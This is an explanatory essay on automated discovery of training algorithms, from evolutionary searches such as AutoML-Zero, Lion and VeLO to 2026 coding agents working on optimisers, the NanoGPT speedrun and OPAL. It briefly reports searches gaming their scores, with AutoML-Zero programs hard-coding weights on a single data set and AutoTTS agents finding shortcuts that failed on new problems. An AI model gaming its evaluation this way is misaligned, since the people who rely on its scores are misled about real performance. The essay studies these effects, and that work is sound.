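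Levin's search gives a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of its running time because it has only length to guide it. A language model can guide a search better because it puts far more probability on plausible code than on gibberish of the same length. Suppose an improvement takes 5,000 bits to write out, but a model asked for ideas would suggest it once in a thousand attempts. Levin's search would give it a 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ share of the time and never find it in practice, while the model would need about a thousand attempts on average. A model that would suggest it only once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts would still be far ahead of Levin's search, but just as useless in practice. On this view, the insight that the assumption leaves out is the probability that a searcher gives to good ideas before testing them.

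The part of Byrnes's argument that still holds is that the outer loop is slow. Evolution had a billion years for blind trial and error. Better proposals do not reduce the time or compute that a full-scale training run takes, so a thousand attempts are feasible only if proxy tasks are reliable or the model can reject most of its bad ideas on its own.

Byrnes predicted that when runs are slow, programmers will look at the results, form hypotheses and run small tests rather than wait for an outer search to make one edit after another. He called this "the usual engineering approach" and meant it as the human alternative to automated search, but laboratories now give much the same job to their agents. His case against blind search therefore applies to automated research only to the extent that the agents' hypotheses are worse than people's.

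Those hypotheses come from a record of ideas people have already had. A model may well suggest temporal-difference learning at the first attempt because its training data describes it, but this doesn't show how often it would suggest an equally good idea that isn't in the record. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017 and count how many attempts it needs to propose the transformer.

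## Searches over spaces that people designed

Before language models could propose training methods, researchers automated the search for such methods by changing candidates at random and keeping the ones that scored well. The procedure varied little between projects.

1. People choose building blocks, such as arithmetic operations or types of network layer, and rules for combining them. These define the search space.
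2. A program generates some candidates from the blocks.
3. Each candidate trains a small model on a proxy task, and the model's accuracy or error on unseen data becomes the candidate's score.
4. The program copies a high-scoring candidate, changes the copy at random, scores it and adds it to the pool. It repeats this step many thousands of times or more.

At the end, people, who also chose the proxy tasks, test the best candidates on larger ones.

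### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to keep human ideas out of the building blocks. They used 65 mathematical operations simple enough to learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each candidate was a program with three parts, all of which started out empty. Setup prepared the memory, Predict turned an input into a guess, and Learn received the right answer and could change the memory.

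At each step the search picked about ten programs at random from a pool of a few hundred, copied the best of them and usually changed the copy. A change could insert or delete an instruction, alter what an instruction operated on, or rewrite a whole part of the program at random. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the pool.

Good programs are rare in a space this open. Even when the researchers allowed only the operations needed to fit a linear function, about one random program in ten million did better than a hand-written reference. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. On data generated by small neural networks, random search found nothing, while evolutionary search found a two-layer network and the code for backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients.

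It did so only when the search scored each program on many data sets. With a single data set, the winning program contained the right weights as constants, so it scored well without being able to learn.

The main experiment used the full list of operations, and its proxy tasks were to tell apart two kinds of small image, each reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. One processor core could try 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so the 10,000 processes would have tried on the order of 10¹³ programs in five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the result beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best program scored 84.1% on full-size images, against 82.2% for that network, and also beat it on three other image data sets.

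This is good evidence that a search can find a learning algorithm from almost nothing, but the algorithm was far behind the practice of 2020. The search space could not represent convolution, which most image models of the time relied on. The techniques in the best program, such as adding noise to the inputs and summing the weights over the course of training, closely resembled known ones. The researchers also had to repair the programs before using them elsewhere. For example, a program might calculate its learning rate (step size) from an expression that happened to give a good value on the proxy tasks, and the researchers had to find that expression and replace it with a tunable number.

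### Random search as a baseline

Searches over network designs did much better by the standards of the time, and Clune cited them in his case for automation. Li and Talwalkar asked how much of this success came from the search methods in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They picked designs at random, stopped training the unpromising ones early, and compared the result with ENAS, a leading method in which a second network learns to propose designs.

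On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, random search reached an error of 2.85%, against ENAS's published 2.89%. On a standard text benchmark, it reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 56.4, against ENAS's 56.3. A newer method, DARTS, still beat random search. But when Li and Talwalkar let all the random candidates share one set of weights, which greatly reduces the computation needed to score each one, random search set a new record for automated design on the text benchmark and came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10. They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

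Random search does well here because experts had already filled the space with good components. Real and colleagues made this point about earlier searches. In their own space, by contrast, good candidates are so rare that random search fails. A search's success may therefore be due to the search method or to the people who designed the space. Comparing the method with random search in the same space helps to separate the two, but early papers on architecture search often left out this comparison or gave random search only a few tries.

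### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched a narrower space for an optimiser that people would adopt. The search started from AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (the momentum, m) and one of its squared gradient (v). AdamW moves the weight in proportion to m/√v, so a weight with very large gradients doesn't take very large steps. It also shrinks each weight slightly at every step (weight decay).

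The search could rewrite AdamW's program using 45 mathematical functions. Scoring one candidate took up to 20 minutes on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. Starting from AdamW helped a great deal. The researchers also tried more than two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

The search led to an optimiser called Lion. With g for the current gradient, w for the weight, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the weight decay, each step is:

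u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Suppose a weight has momentum 0.5 and its latest gradient is −1. The mixture is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is positive, so the weight moves down by η even though the latest gradient alone would have moved it up. The momentum then becomes 0.495 − 0.01 = 0.485. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves the same distance at every step, and only the direction depends on the gradients. Lion doesn't store v, so it uses less memory. One image model that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW needed only 8 with Lion.

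The program the search produced was recognisably an edited AdamW. Where AdamW divides by the square root of v, it divided a number by the square root of its own square, which gives the number's sign. It also contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful, which the researchers removed by hand. People had already designed optimisers that use only the sign of the momentum. Lion's new feature is its pair of averaging factors, 0.9 for choosing the direction and 0.99 for the longer-running average. When Chen and colleagues used a single factor for both, Lion lost its advantage on image models.

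The full-scale tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies, so transfer was a serious problem. Chen and colleagues tracked the best candidates' scores on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point in a run, these scores began to fall while proxy scores kept rising, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. They therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times the size of the proxy. If a program beat the baseline there, they tested it on a task 100 times the size of the proxy.

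Lion did well on images, where it matched AdamW's accuracy with up to five times less computation. On one collection of books it trained a language model twice as fast as AdamW. But with 1.6 trillion words and word-pieces of high-quality text and models of up to 7.5 billion weights, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. (The models trained with Lion did score somewhat higher on other language tasks.)

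Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) later confirmed, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, that Lion brings no speed-up in language modelling. They tuned Lion and AdamW separately on models of 130 to 520 million weights. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. For language models, the search produced an optimiser that saves memory and is about as fast as the one it started from.

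A more recent evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found sign-based updates, this time combined with AdamW-style averages. The paper presents this agreement as evidence that sign updates work well, but the evidence is fairly weak for full-scale training. The search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and an optimiser that does well in short runs may not do well in long ones.

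### VeLO

Lion's rule is short and readable. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, instead trained a neural network to be the optimiser. Its inputs are the gradients, their running averages, the current error and the fraction of training completed, and its output is the change to each weight. A fairly large network processes each block of weights as a whole and sets up a tiny network, which calculates the update for every weight in the block. This division reduces the computation needed for each step.

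The researchers trained VeLO by using it to train small models on a wide variety of tasks. They made small random changes to VeLO's weights, saw which ones lowered the small models' final error, and moved the weights in the direction of those changes. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times as many chip-days as the search for Lion, though the comparison is rough because the chips were different.

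Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks similar to the ones it had trained on. They tuned the learning rate of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and measured how many steps it needed to reach the same error as VeLO. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half, and more than sixteen times faster on 14%. It had also learned, without being programmed to, to start with small updates and shrink them again towards the end of training, as engineers do.

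The researchers reported that VeLO fell behind ordinary optimisers on models with more than roughly 500 million weights. Very few of its training tasks had used models even a twentieth that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, even with four times as much data per step. Its performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its training.

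Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, then tested VeLO independently on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. They compared it with five ordinary optimisers using default settings. An optimiser scores 1 on the benchmark if it is the fastest to reach a target on every task. For speed at reducing the training error, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO scored 0.19.

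VeLO did better on unseen data, with 0.71 against 0.49 for the best ordinary optimiser. Rezk and colleagues suspected this was partly accidental. Some of the models were overfitting (memorising their training data), so an optimiser that reduced the training error less could produce a better model.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to tell it in advance how many steps the run will last, and this number strongly affected the results. On one task VeLO reached the training target in time only when they gave it 75% of the true number, and on another only when they gave it the full number.

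Metz and colleagues had run six MLCommons tasks and found that VeLO matched or beat a tuned Adam on five, so the two groups partly disagree even on the same benchmark. Four tasks are too few to settle how good VeLO is in general, but the results do cast doubt on whether it justifies the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it. That much compute is worthwhile only if the optimiser saves time on a great many new problems.

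### DiscoRL

The best result for a searched algorithm comes from reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). People normally write the rule that updates an agent's behaviour and predictions from its experience. DiscoRL, a system that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns this rule. According to their account, quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the method learned from the accumulated experience of a population of agents in many complex environments.

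*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a version called Disco57 beat the rules that people had designed on a standard benchmark of Atari video games. Its score of 13.86 is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three game benchmarks that were not used to find it. Another version, Disco103, was found using a more varied set of environments and performed better still.

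The rule differs in substance from existing ones. Google DeepMind's project page, *disco rl*, reports that agents using the rule learn to predict things that existing rules do not train them to predict, such as the approach of a large reward or how undecided the agent will soon be about what to do.

DiscoRL is therefore the clearest counterexample to the idea that automated search only rediscovers or slightly edits what people have done. The evidence for DiscoRL still comes from the group that built it, as the evidence for VeLO did at first. Independent comparisons have been scarce in this field. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

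### How a weak baseline inflates a speed-up

A claimed speed-up depends as much on how well the old method was tuned as on the new method. Suppose a well-tuned AdamW needs 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach a given error, and a badly tuned one needs 20 billion. A new optimiser that needs 10 billion is no better than well-tuned AdamW, but it will appear twice as fast in a paper that compares it with the badly tuned version.

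Wen and colleagues found that several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model of about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speed-up as large as those claimed for many of the new optimisers.

Comparing the two optimisers with the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings differ. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them.

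To compare eleven optimisers fairly, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept any change that reduced the error noticeably, and went round all the settings until nothing helped. They did this separately for each optimiser at several model sizes and with different amounts of data. Then they fitted a curve to AdamW's results, giving its error L for D tokens of training:

L(D) = αD⁻ᴮ + β

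If a new optimiser reaches some error with D_new tokens, the curve gives the number D_AdamW that AdamW would need for the same error. The speed-up is D_AdamW / D_new. No optimiser in the study was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, so the largest gain came from correcting one number in an old recipe. Finding that number is routine for an automated search, which only has to try several values and compare the errors.

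They also found that an optimiser can lead for most of a run and still lose at the end, because the ranking often changes as the learning rate falls towards zero. This is a particular problem for automated search, because stopping runs early is one of the main ways to save compute and can lead the search to select the wrong optimiser.

### Muon, a rival that people designed

People designed all of the fastest optimisers in Wen and colleagues' comparison. The best known is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The weights of a network layer form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers that transforms one list of numbers into another. Muon updates this matrix as a whole, while AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately.

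It first mixes the momentum and the latest gradient into a matrix M, much as Lion does. M usually changes the layer strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon evens this out by applying the following formula five times, with suitable constants a, b and c:

M ← aM + bM(MᵀM) + cM(MᵀM)²

M's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each direction. Each application turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵, and the constants make repeated applications push the values towards 1. A direction of strength 0.9 and one of strength 0.1 therefore end up with about the same influence on the layer. Lion's sign function has a similar effect on individual weights, whereas Muon acts on directions that involve many weights.

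Earlier work reported that Muon doubled training speed. Muon and closely related optimisers showed much smaller gains over a well-tuned AdamW, and those gains shrank as models grew.

| Model size (weights) | Best speed-up over tuned AdamW | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | about 1.4 times | 29% |
| 300–520 million | about 1.3 times | 23% |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times | 9% |

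The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 comes from the paper's abstract, and the detailed results broadly support it. However, 1.4 is the highest value for the smallest model, and elsewhere the paper gives 1.3 for that size, so the typical fall is somewhat smaller. The result at 1.2 billion weights is less certain than the rest. Full tuning took too much compute at that size, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from the smaller models. They checked the prediction with full tuning only for AdamW, and a poor prediction for Muon would make its gain look smaller than it is.

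However, the table counts tokens rather than time. Muon's extra matrix calculations can make each step up to 10% longer, which would cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon was also no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a slightly modified AdamW, and it no longer improved the model's average score on other language tasks.

Wen and colleagues predicted from these trends that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of data. This is a long extrapolation, since their models had at most 1.2 billion weights. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger language model, trained it with a variant of Muon, so they evidently expected a benefit at that scale. Another group's comparison ranked two AdamW variants above Muon, probably because it used much smaller batches of data for each step.

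In tests on language modelling, the best human design was 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, while Lion roughly equalled AdamW and VeLO failed on large models. Lion's search space partly explains the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that it was biased towards methods like AdamW and lacked the functions needed to build advanced second-order optimisers such as Shampoo, an early member of the matrix-based family that later produced Muon. The search was largely confined to the less promising family because the people who designed the space didn't know which family would work better.

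### Consequences for the four claims

*Existence* seems to hold in a modest form, since Muon is better than AdamW, at least for small models. It is unclear how much better an optimiser could get. The matrix-based methods use quite different rules but all gain about 1.3 times on models of up to 520 million weights. They may be near a limit for optimisers of this kind, or their designers may only have had similar ideas. Reinforcement learning seems to have had more room for improvement. Goldie and colleagues note that its algorithms are often adapted from other kinds of machine learning and don't suit it particularly well, which may be why a search could beat them.

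Searches can find working algorithms, and in DiscoRL's case better ones than people had written, but there is no reason to think that any of these projects found the best algorithm in its space. Searches can also test far fewer candidates as the tests become more realistic. AutoML-Zero could evaluate about 10¹³ programs, while each run of the Lion search evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000 and needed AdamW as a starting point. This reliance on AdamW fits Byrnes's complaint that people supply most of the design in such searches.

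The searched optimisers did worst at *transfer*. Both Lion and VeLO did relatively worse on larger language models. But the advantage of Muon, which people designed, also shrank with model size, so the difficulty comes from developing methods on small models, whether a person or a machine does it. DiscoRL's rule worked on new games, and more variety in the search made it stronger. VeLO had trained on an enormous range of tasks, but nearly all of them were small, and the variety did not prevent its decline on larger models. Including more kinds of problem in a search apparently helps the result transfer to new kinds, but transfer to larger models may require including larger models, which is far more expensive.

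The experiments count against *sufficiency*, because people chose the building blocks and the proxies, cleaned up the winning programs and decided which results to trust. Even a seemingly clear objective, such as speed-up over AdamW, can mislead. For years, researchers reported large speed-ups that were mostly due to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. A search with that objective takes the AdamW settings as given, so somebody outside the search has to check them.

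## Language-model agents set to find better training methods

In 2026, several groups used language models to write candidate training methods, which earlier searches had generated through random changes. These models can draw on the literature and rewrite whole programs, so they can propose Muon without anyone adding it to a list of building blocks. They can also use the log of a failed run to suggest a possible cause, whereas the search that led to Lion used only each candidate's score.

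### From a prompt to an accepted change

The model works through a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which lets it edit files, run commands and look at the output. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes how to turn such an agent into a research assistant that works on its own for hours or days. A project goes roughly as follows.

1. A researcher supplies a question, a measure of success, working code and notes on what people have already tried.
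2. The agent asks about anything unclear, then writes the instructions, a plan and a list of tasks into files.
3. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent picks an idea and edits the code, changing one thing per experiment.
4. It runs a quick check first and moves on to the full benchmark in stages.
5. It writes the result and its analysis into a report, updates the list of tasks and returns to step 3.

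Karpathy's autoresearch uses a simpler version of this loop, in which the agent keeps the changes that improve the score and drops the rest.

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) describes how one such change came about. The task was to train a small generator of handwritten digits, which people had set up with AdamW. An agent guessed that Muon would work better on the network's convolutions, the layers that apply the same small filter all over an image. It wrote a miniature version of the task that could run on an ordinary processor and trained it with and without Muon. Muon helped in every configuration, and in one it reduced the error after 3,000 steps from 0.188 to 0.174. The agent noted that the idea was still untested on the real task. Other agents then tested it there, and the score roughly doubled in both test runs. Lu and colleagues did not rerun the task with only this change, so other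 edits may have contributed.

The agent built its own proxy tasks, whereas people chose the ones used in the search for Lion. Muon already existed, so the agent contributed by guessing that it would help on this network and finding a way to check this with little compute.

People still do a good deal of the work. Zimmer and colleagues warn that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long and cannot guarantee that its ideas are new, so the researcher has to redirect it, check the results and know the literature. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* likewise leaves the goals, the strategy and the final decision to the researcher. In NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex built a visual counting exercise from scratch and trained a small model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. Because the agent also wrote the exercise, the result is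 weak evidence that the model got better at counting in general.

### Agents in a public speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. One track scores entries by the number of training steps they take to reach a validation loss (the error on unseen text) of 3.28. Competitors on this track may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and a few other settings. The track is a nearly ideal problem for automated search because the score is a single number and each run is short.

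In May 2026, Prime Intellect let two agents work on this track for two weeks, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The contest's reference version of Muon needs 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950. The company compared these results with a human record of 2,990 steps, which Claude Code beat by 2%.

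The agents may have owed part of that result to people. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun*, an AI-written summary of the experiment, reports that the agents were good at tuning settings and recombining known methods but limited in producing entirely new ideas. It also reports that they needed human records to keep improving. If the summary is accurate, most of the gain came from tuning and recombination, and some of the ideas the agents recombined had come from their human competitors only weeks earlier.

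Prime Intellect later ran a much larger test, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It covered 153 runs by 18 models, with several runs per model. Each run had eight H200s and up to about eight days. The table gives some of the best results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Length of run (days) | Share of gap to human record closed |
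|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 26.8% |

The percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. So people were ahead again by the time of this test, and no agent matched their record. The table shows each model's best run, and a typical run did worse.

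The models differed much less after 24 hours than at the end. Fable 5 made half of its improvement after the first day, while Sonnet 5 gained only 15 more steps in its second. Longer runs explain part of the wider gap at the end, but GPT-5.6 Sol had six days and still finished well behind Opus 5, which had three. Models seem to vary a lot in their ability to keep finding improvements after the easy ones have run out.

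A record in this contest is a narrow achievement because every run uses the same small model, text and target. The contest counts steps, so it does not penalise an optimiser for doing more calculation at each step. The leaderboard is also a poor guide to how good the older methods are, because anyone trying to set a record has little reason to keep tuning AdamW. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaderboard lists 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,250 for a tuned Muon, which makes Muon 1.7 times as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned both optimisers at a similar model size, they found that Muon was at most about 1.4 times as fast.

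Karpathy's test of his agent's changes on a larger model, though still a small one, is better evidence of transfer than a contest record.

### Additions to Muon

Other agents have looked for a new optimiser that people could use elsewhere. In a case study by Zimmer and colleagues, an agent reportedly ran more than 40 experiments on Muon and found a version whose perplexity on unseen text was about 5% lower than Muon's and about 8% lower than AdamW's. The new version makes a small change to Muon by normalising the momentum matrix before the orthogonalisation step, which evens out how strongly the matrix acts in different directions.

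The normalisation can matter only if it rescales parts of the matrix separately, such as its rows, because orthogonalisation discards the matrix's overall scale. For example, suppose the momentum has the rows (10, 0) and (1, 1). Orthogonalising it exactly gives about (1.00, −0.09) and (0.09, 1.00). The large first row barely turns, while the small second row turns by about 40 degrees to become perpendicular to it. Scaling both rows to length one beforehand gives about (0.92, −0.38) and (0.38, 0.92), and each row turns by 22.5 degrees. Without normalisation, then, the parts of a layer with large gradients mostly determine the direction in which the other parts move.

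Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 5% lower perplexity means a loss about 0.05 lower. That would be a useful gain if it held for large models, but it could shrink as models grow, as Muon's advantage over AdamW did. Testing this would require tuning all three optimisers separately at several model sizes.

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts what its agents can write, because agents that write arbitrary code often produce optimisers that crash or that nobody can interpret. The agents instead use a small language of typed parts, which cover things such as the direction of the update, its scale and what the optimiser stores between steps. Each part accepts only a specified kind of object, so an operation on matrices will not accept a single number. A compiler rejects invalid combinations before training starts.

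The system divides the work among four agents:

- The Theorist proposes a hypothesis, such as that normalising rows will help.
- The Designer turns it into several different optimisers.
- The Engineer compiles them, repairs errors and trains models with them.
- The Reviewer scores the results for performance, novelty, memory use and behaviour at larger sizes, and stores its criticisms for the next round.

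If the search keeps failing, the Reviewer can request an addition to the language, such as an operation that blends two updates smoothly, to avoid the limits of a fixed search space like Lion's. But the additions are shorthand for combinations of existing parts, so they make some optimisers shorter to write, and therefore easier to find, without making any new ones possible. People had also included Muon's central operation in the language from the start.

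The search produced an optimiser called RS-MR, which combines a row-normalised, Muon-type update with an overall damping factor and a gate that softens the update separately for each block of the matrix. It is therefore a recombination of known ideas. Li and colleagues report that RS-MR consistently beat Muon in their own tests on language models while using about as much memory. It applies only to the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW updates the other parameters.

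The way they selected RS-MR is encouraging. Candidates had to pass through progressively larger stages, and the final choice depended on long training runs. RS-MR did not win on the short proxy tasks, so a search that stopped there would have picked another candidate. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that the ranking of optimisers can change late in training. However, the evidence comes from the group that ran the search, under its own protocol.

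Both searches added a normalisation to Muon. This may be a real improvement that people had underused. Alternatively, language models trained on the same papers may tend to produce the same suggestions, in which case the agreement is much weaker evidence of an improvement.

### A search that never runs the model

Training runs account for most of the cost of these searches. AutoTTS, which a team from four American universities, Google and Meta published in May 2026, needed none during its search because it looked for a way to manage a model's repeated attempts at a problem, not a way to train the model. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes the project. A language model can do better on a hard problem by attempting it several times and comparing the answers. A rule decides how many attempts to start, which ones to continue and when to stop, and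 people have normally written that rule by hand.

The researchers first had the model generate several attempts at each problem and stored them. The search scored each rule by replaying the stored attempts and checking which answer the rule would have reached and how much text it would have used. Claude Code wrote a rule, read the replay logs, looked for weaknesses and wrote another. The search took 160 minutes and reportedly cost $39.90.

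Replay works because the rule controls only how much of each attempt to use, not what the attempt contains. A new optimiser changes every later step of the training run, so no stored run can show what that optimiser would have done. The low cost of AutoTTS is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding training methods, although it shows how much a search can gain from a cheap and accurate way to score candidates.

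The resulting rule used about 70% less text than a crude baseline, which generates 64 answers and takes the most common one, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers also compared it with newer rules that people had written, on mathematics problems and using models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In the four comparisons that The Decoder shows, the discovered rule did at least as well as these with the same amount of computation.

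AutoTTS also arguably produced a new idea. Its rule tracks how the model's confidence changes over several rounds, while other methods stop as soon as a majority of the answers agree. If confidence is flat, the rule starts more attempts. It gives extra computation to attempts that agree with the current majority, and drops the others only if they keep diverging for several rounds. The researchers think people could hardly have designed this coordination by hand. But the individual steps are easy to understand, and nobody has tested how well people would do with the same replay system and logs.

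The team also tested the rule on a model from a different family and on a set of science questions outside mathematics, and it kept its advantage on both. But this depended on a human decision to limit the search space to rules with only one adjustable setting, which controlled all of a rule's internal thresholds. Without this restriction, the agent found extreme shortcuts that saved a great deal of computation during the search but lost accuracy on new problems.

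When the researchers gave the agent only the final scores, without the detailed logs, it produced a rule that used more computation and was less accurate. This is direct evidence that reading logs helps an agent, and the earlier searches could not read them.

### Rewriting the optimiser during training

An optimiser that a search finds on one task still has to transfer to the next. Bai and colleagues avoid the need for transfer with OPAL, a system in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 changes the target model's training recipe while that model trains. OPAL starts from an ordinary recipe and uses nothing learned from earlier runs.

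The agent writes an optimiser, which updates the weights at every step, and a second program that takes whatever measurements the agent chooses. For example, the second program might check whether successive gradients in some part of the network point in opposite directions, which suggests that the steps are too large. The agent periodically reads the measurements and can rewrite either program.

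In one run, which trained an image generator called RAEv2-B, the agent tested the learning rate by switching between 1.5 and 2 times the official value for a few hundred steps each. The error fell faster at 2, so the agent kept that value. It later tried 2.5 and 2.75 and went back to 2. It also raised the momentum factor from 0.95 to 0.98, saw the error rise and cancelled the test early. In another run, the agent logged 18 gradient spikes and traced 17 to one small component. It then set a separate gradient limit for each part of the network, so a spike in that component no longer shrank the updates everywhere else.

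These are sensible engineering steps, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that human experts could take them too, with more effort. Nearly all of the changes are tuning or known methods. For example, many of the agents replaced AdamW with Muon for the main weight matrices.

The results are good where nobody had tuned the recipe. On the image generator LightningDiT-XL/1, OPAL lowered FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 5.15 to 4.33. With guidance, a standard technique for improving the images, FID fell from 2.18 to 1.83. On RAEv2-B, whose official recipe already uses a variant of Muon, FID fell from 3.39 to 3.19.

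For language, Bai and colleagues trained the speedrun's model, which has 162 million weights by their count, on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz, and on the original text with a quarter of the usual batch size. In each case, OPAL matched or beat the best of five leaderboard recipes. However, they made only simple adjustments to the leaderboard recipes for the new settings. For the smaller batch, they divided every learning rate by four and did not search for the best value.

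Their experiment on Amharic shows how much this can matter. It used a model with 125 million weights and a standard recipe that nobody had tuned for the language. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode a sentence, so lower is better.

| Method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| AdamW with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
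| OPAL, starting from that AdamW recipe | 80.73 |

The best AdamW recipe used twenty times the standard learning rate and beat OPAL's first run without any agent. Starting from this better recipe, OPAL gained only another 0.16 bits. The badly tuned GPT-3 recipe in the previous section was a similar case. OPAL got most of the gain in one training run, while the sweep needed four, so it is a good choice for someone with enough compute for only one run. But it did not find much that a simple sweep would have missed.

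The same caution applies to a test of overfitting in which Bai and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the training images. OPAL reached 78.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 73.5% for AdamW. But averaging AdamW's weights over training, a standard remedy, gave 77.5%.

A more impressive test used faults that no fixed recipe was designed to handle. The researchers replaced the training data with random images and labels during four stretches of a run, without telling the agent. OPAL lost 50 and 66 percentage points of accuracy in the first two stretches, about as much as the ordinary optimisers. The agent then wrote a filter that held back batches with unusually high error. OPAL lost 12 points in the third stretch and none in the fourth, while the comparison methods with some protection of their own still lost between 28 and 76 points each time.

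Bai and colleagues ran most experiments only once and a few three times, so small differences, including the 0.16 bits on Amharic, could be due to chance, especially since the agent's decisions vary from run to run. They write that most runs beat the recipe they started from, so some did not. The gains were smallest on the speedrun's original task, where the run is short and many people have already tuned the recipe.

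Pausing training while the agent ran made it take 1.30 to 4.39 times as long. Letting training continue reduced this to 1.01 to 1.14 times, but the edits arrived slightly late. On LightningDiT-XL/1, the agent made about 100 decisions for $6.42, compared with about $510 for the training. OPAL doesn't yet support splitting a model across many chips, which the largest models require, so its value for them is unknown.

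### Do the gains fit only one setting?

One objection to all these searches is that an agent that runs thousands of experiments with the same model and data will find settings that suit that model and data, and some of those settings will be useless or harmful elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested this more directly than the other groups. They built on OPAL by letting an agent keep notes and code between runs. A second agent revised the notes and code over five generations, using results from three small tasks: classifying images, training a language model of 34 million weights and generating digits. Lu and colleagues then tried the revised notes and code on six tasks that they had not used in the selection.

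For each task they measured the improvement over the original recipe in units of that recipe's normal variation:

z = (new result − average result of the original recipe) / standard deviation of the original recipe

with the sign reversed where lower is better. The original recipe for the small language model had an average loss of 4.480 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The final agents reached 4.307, so z is 0.173 / 0.008, or about 22. On image classification, accuracy rose from 94.60% to 94.78%, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so z is only about 1. An average of such scores depends heavily on the tasks whose results vary least.

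The table gives the averages with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent. The last column covers the three new tasks in ordinary machine learning.

| Method | Tasks used in the search | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe with the best of five learning rates | +3.46 | +0.49 |
| Agent without notes | +10.48 | +8.71 |
| Agent with notes from generation 1 | +11.49 | +9.75 |
| Agent with notes from generation 3 | +13.91 | +7.51 |
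| Agent with the final notes | +14.33 | +8.23 |
| Final code with default settings, no agent | +9.71 | −21.80 |

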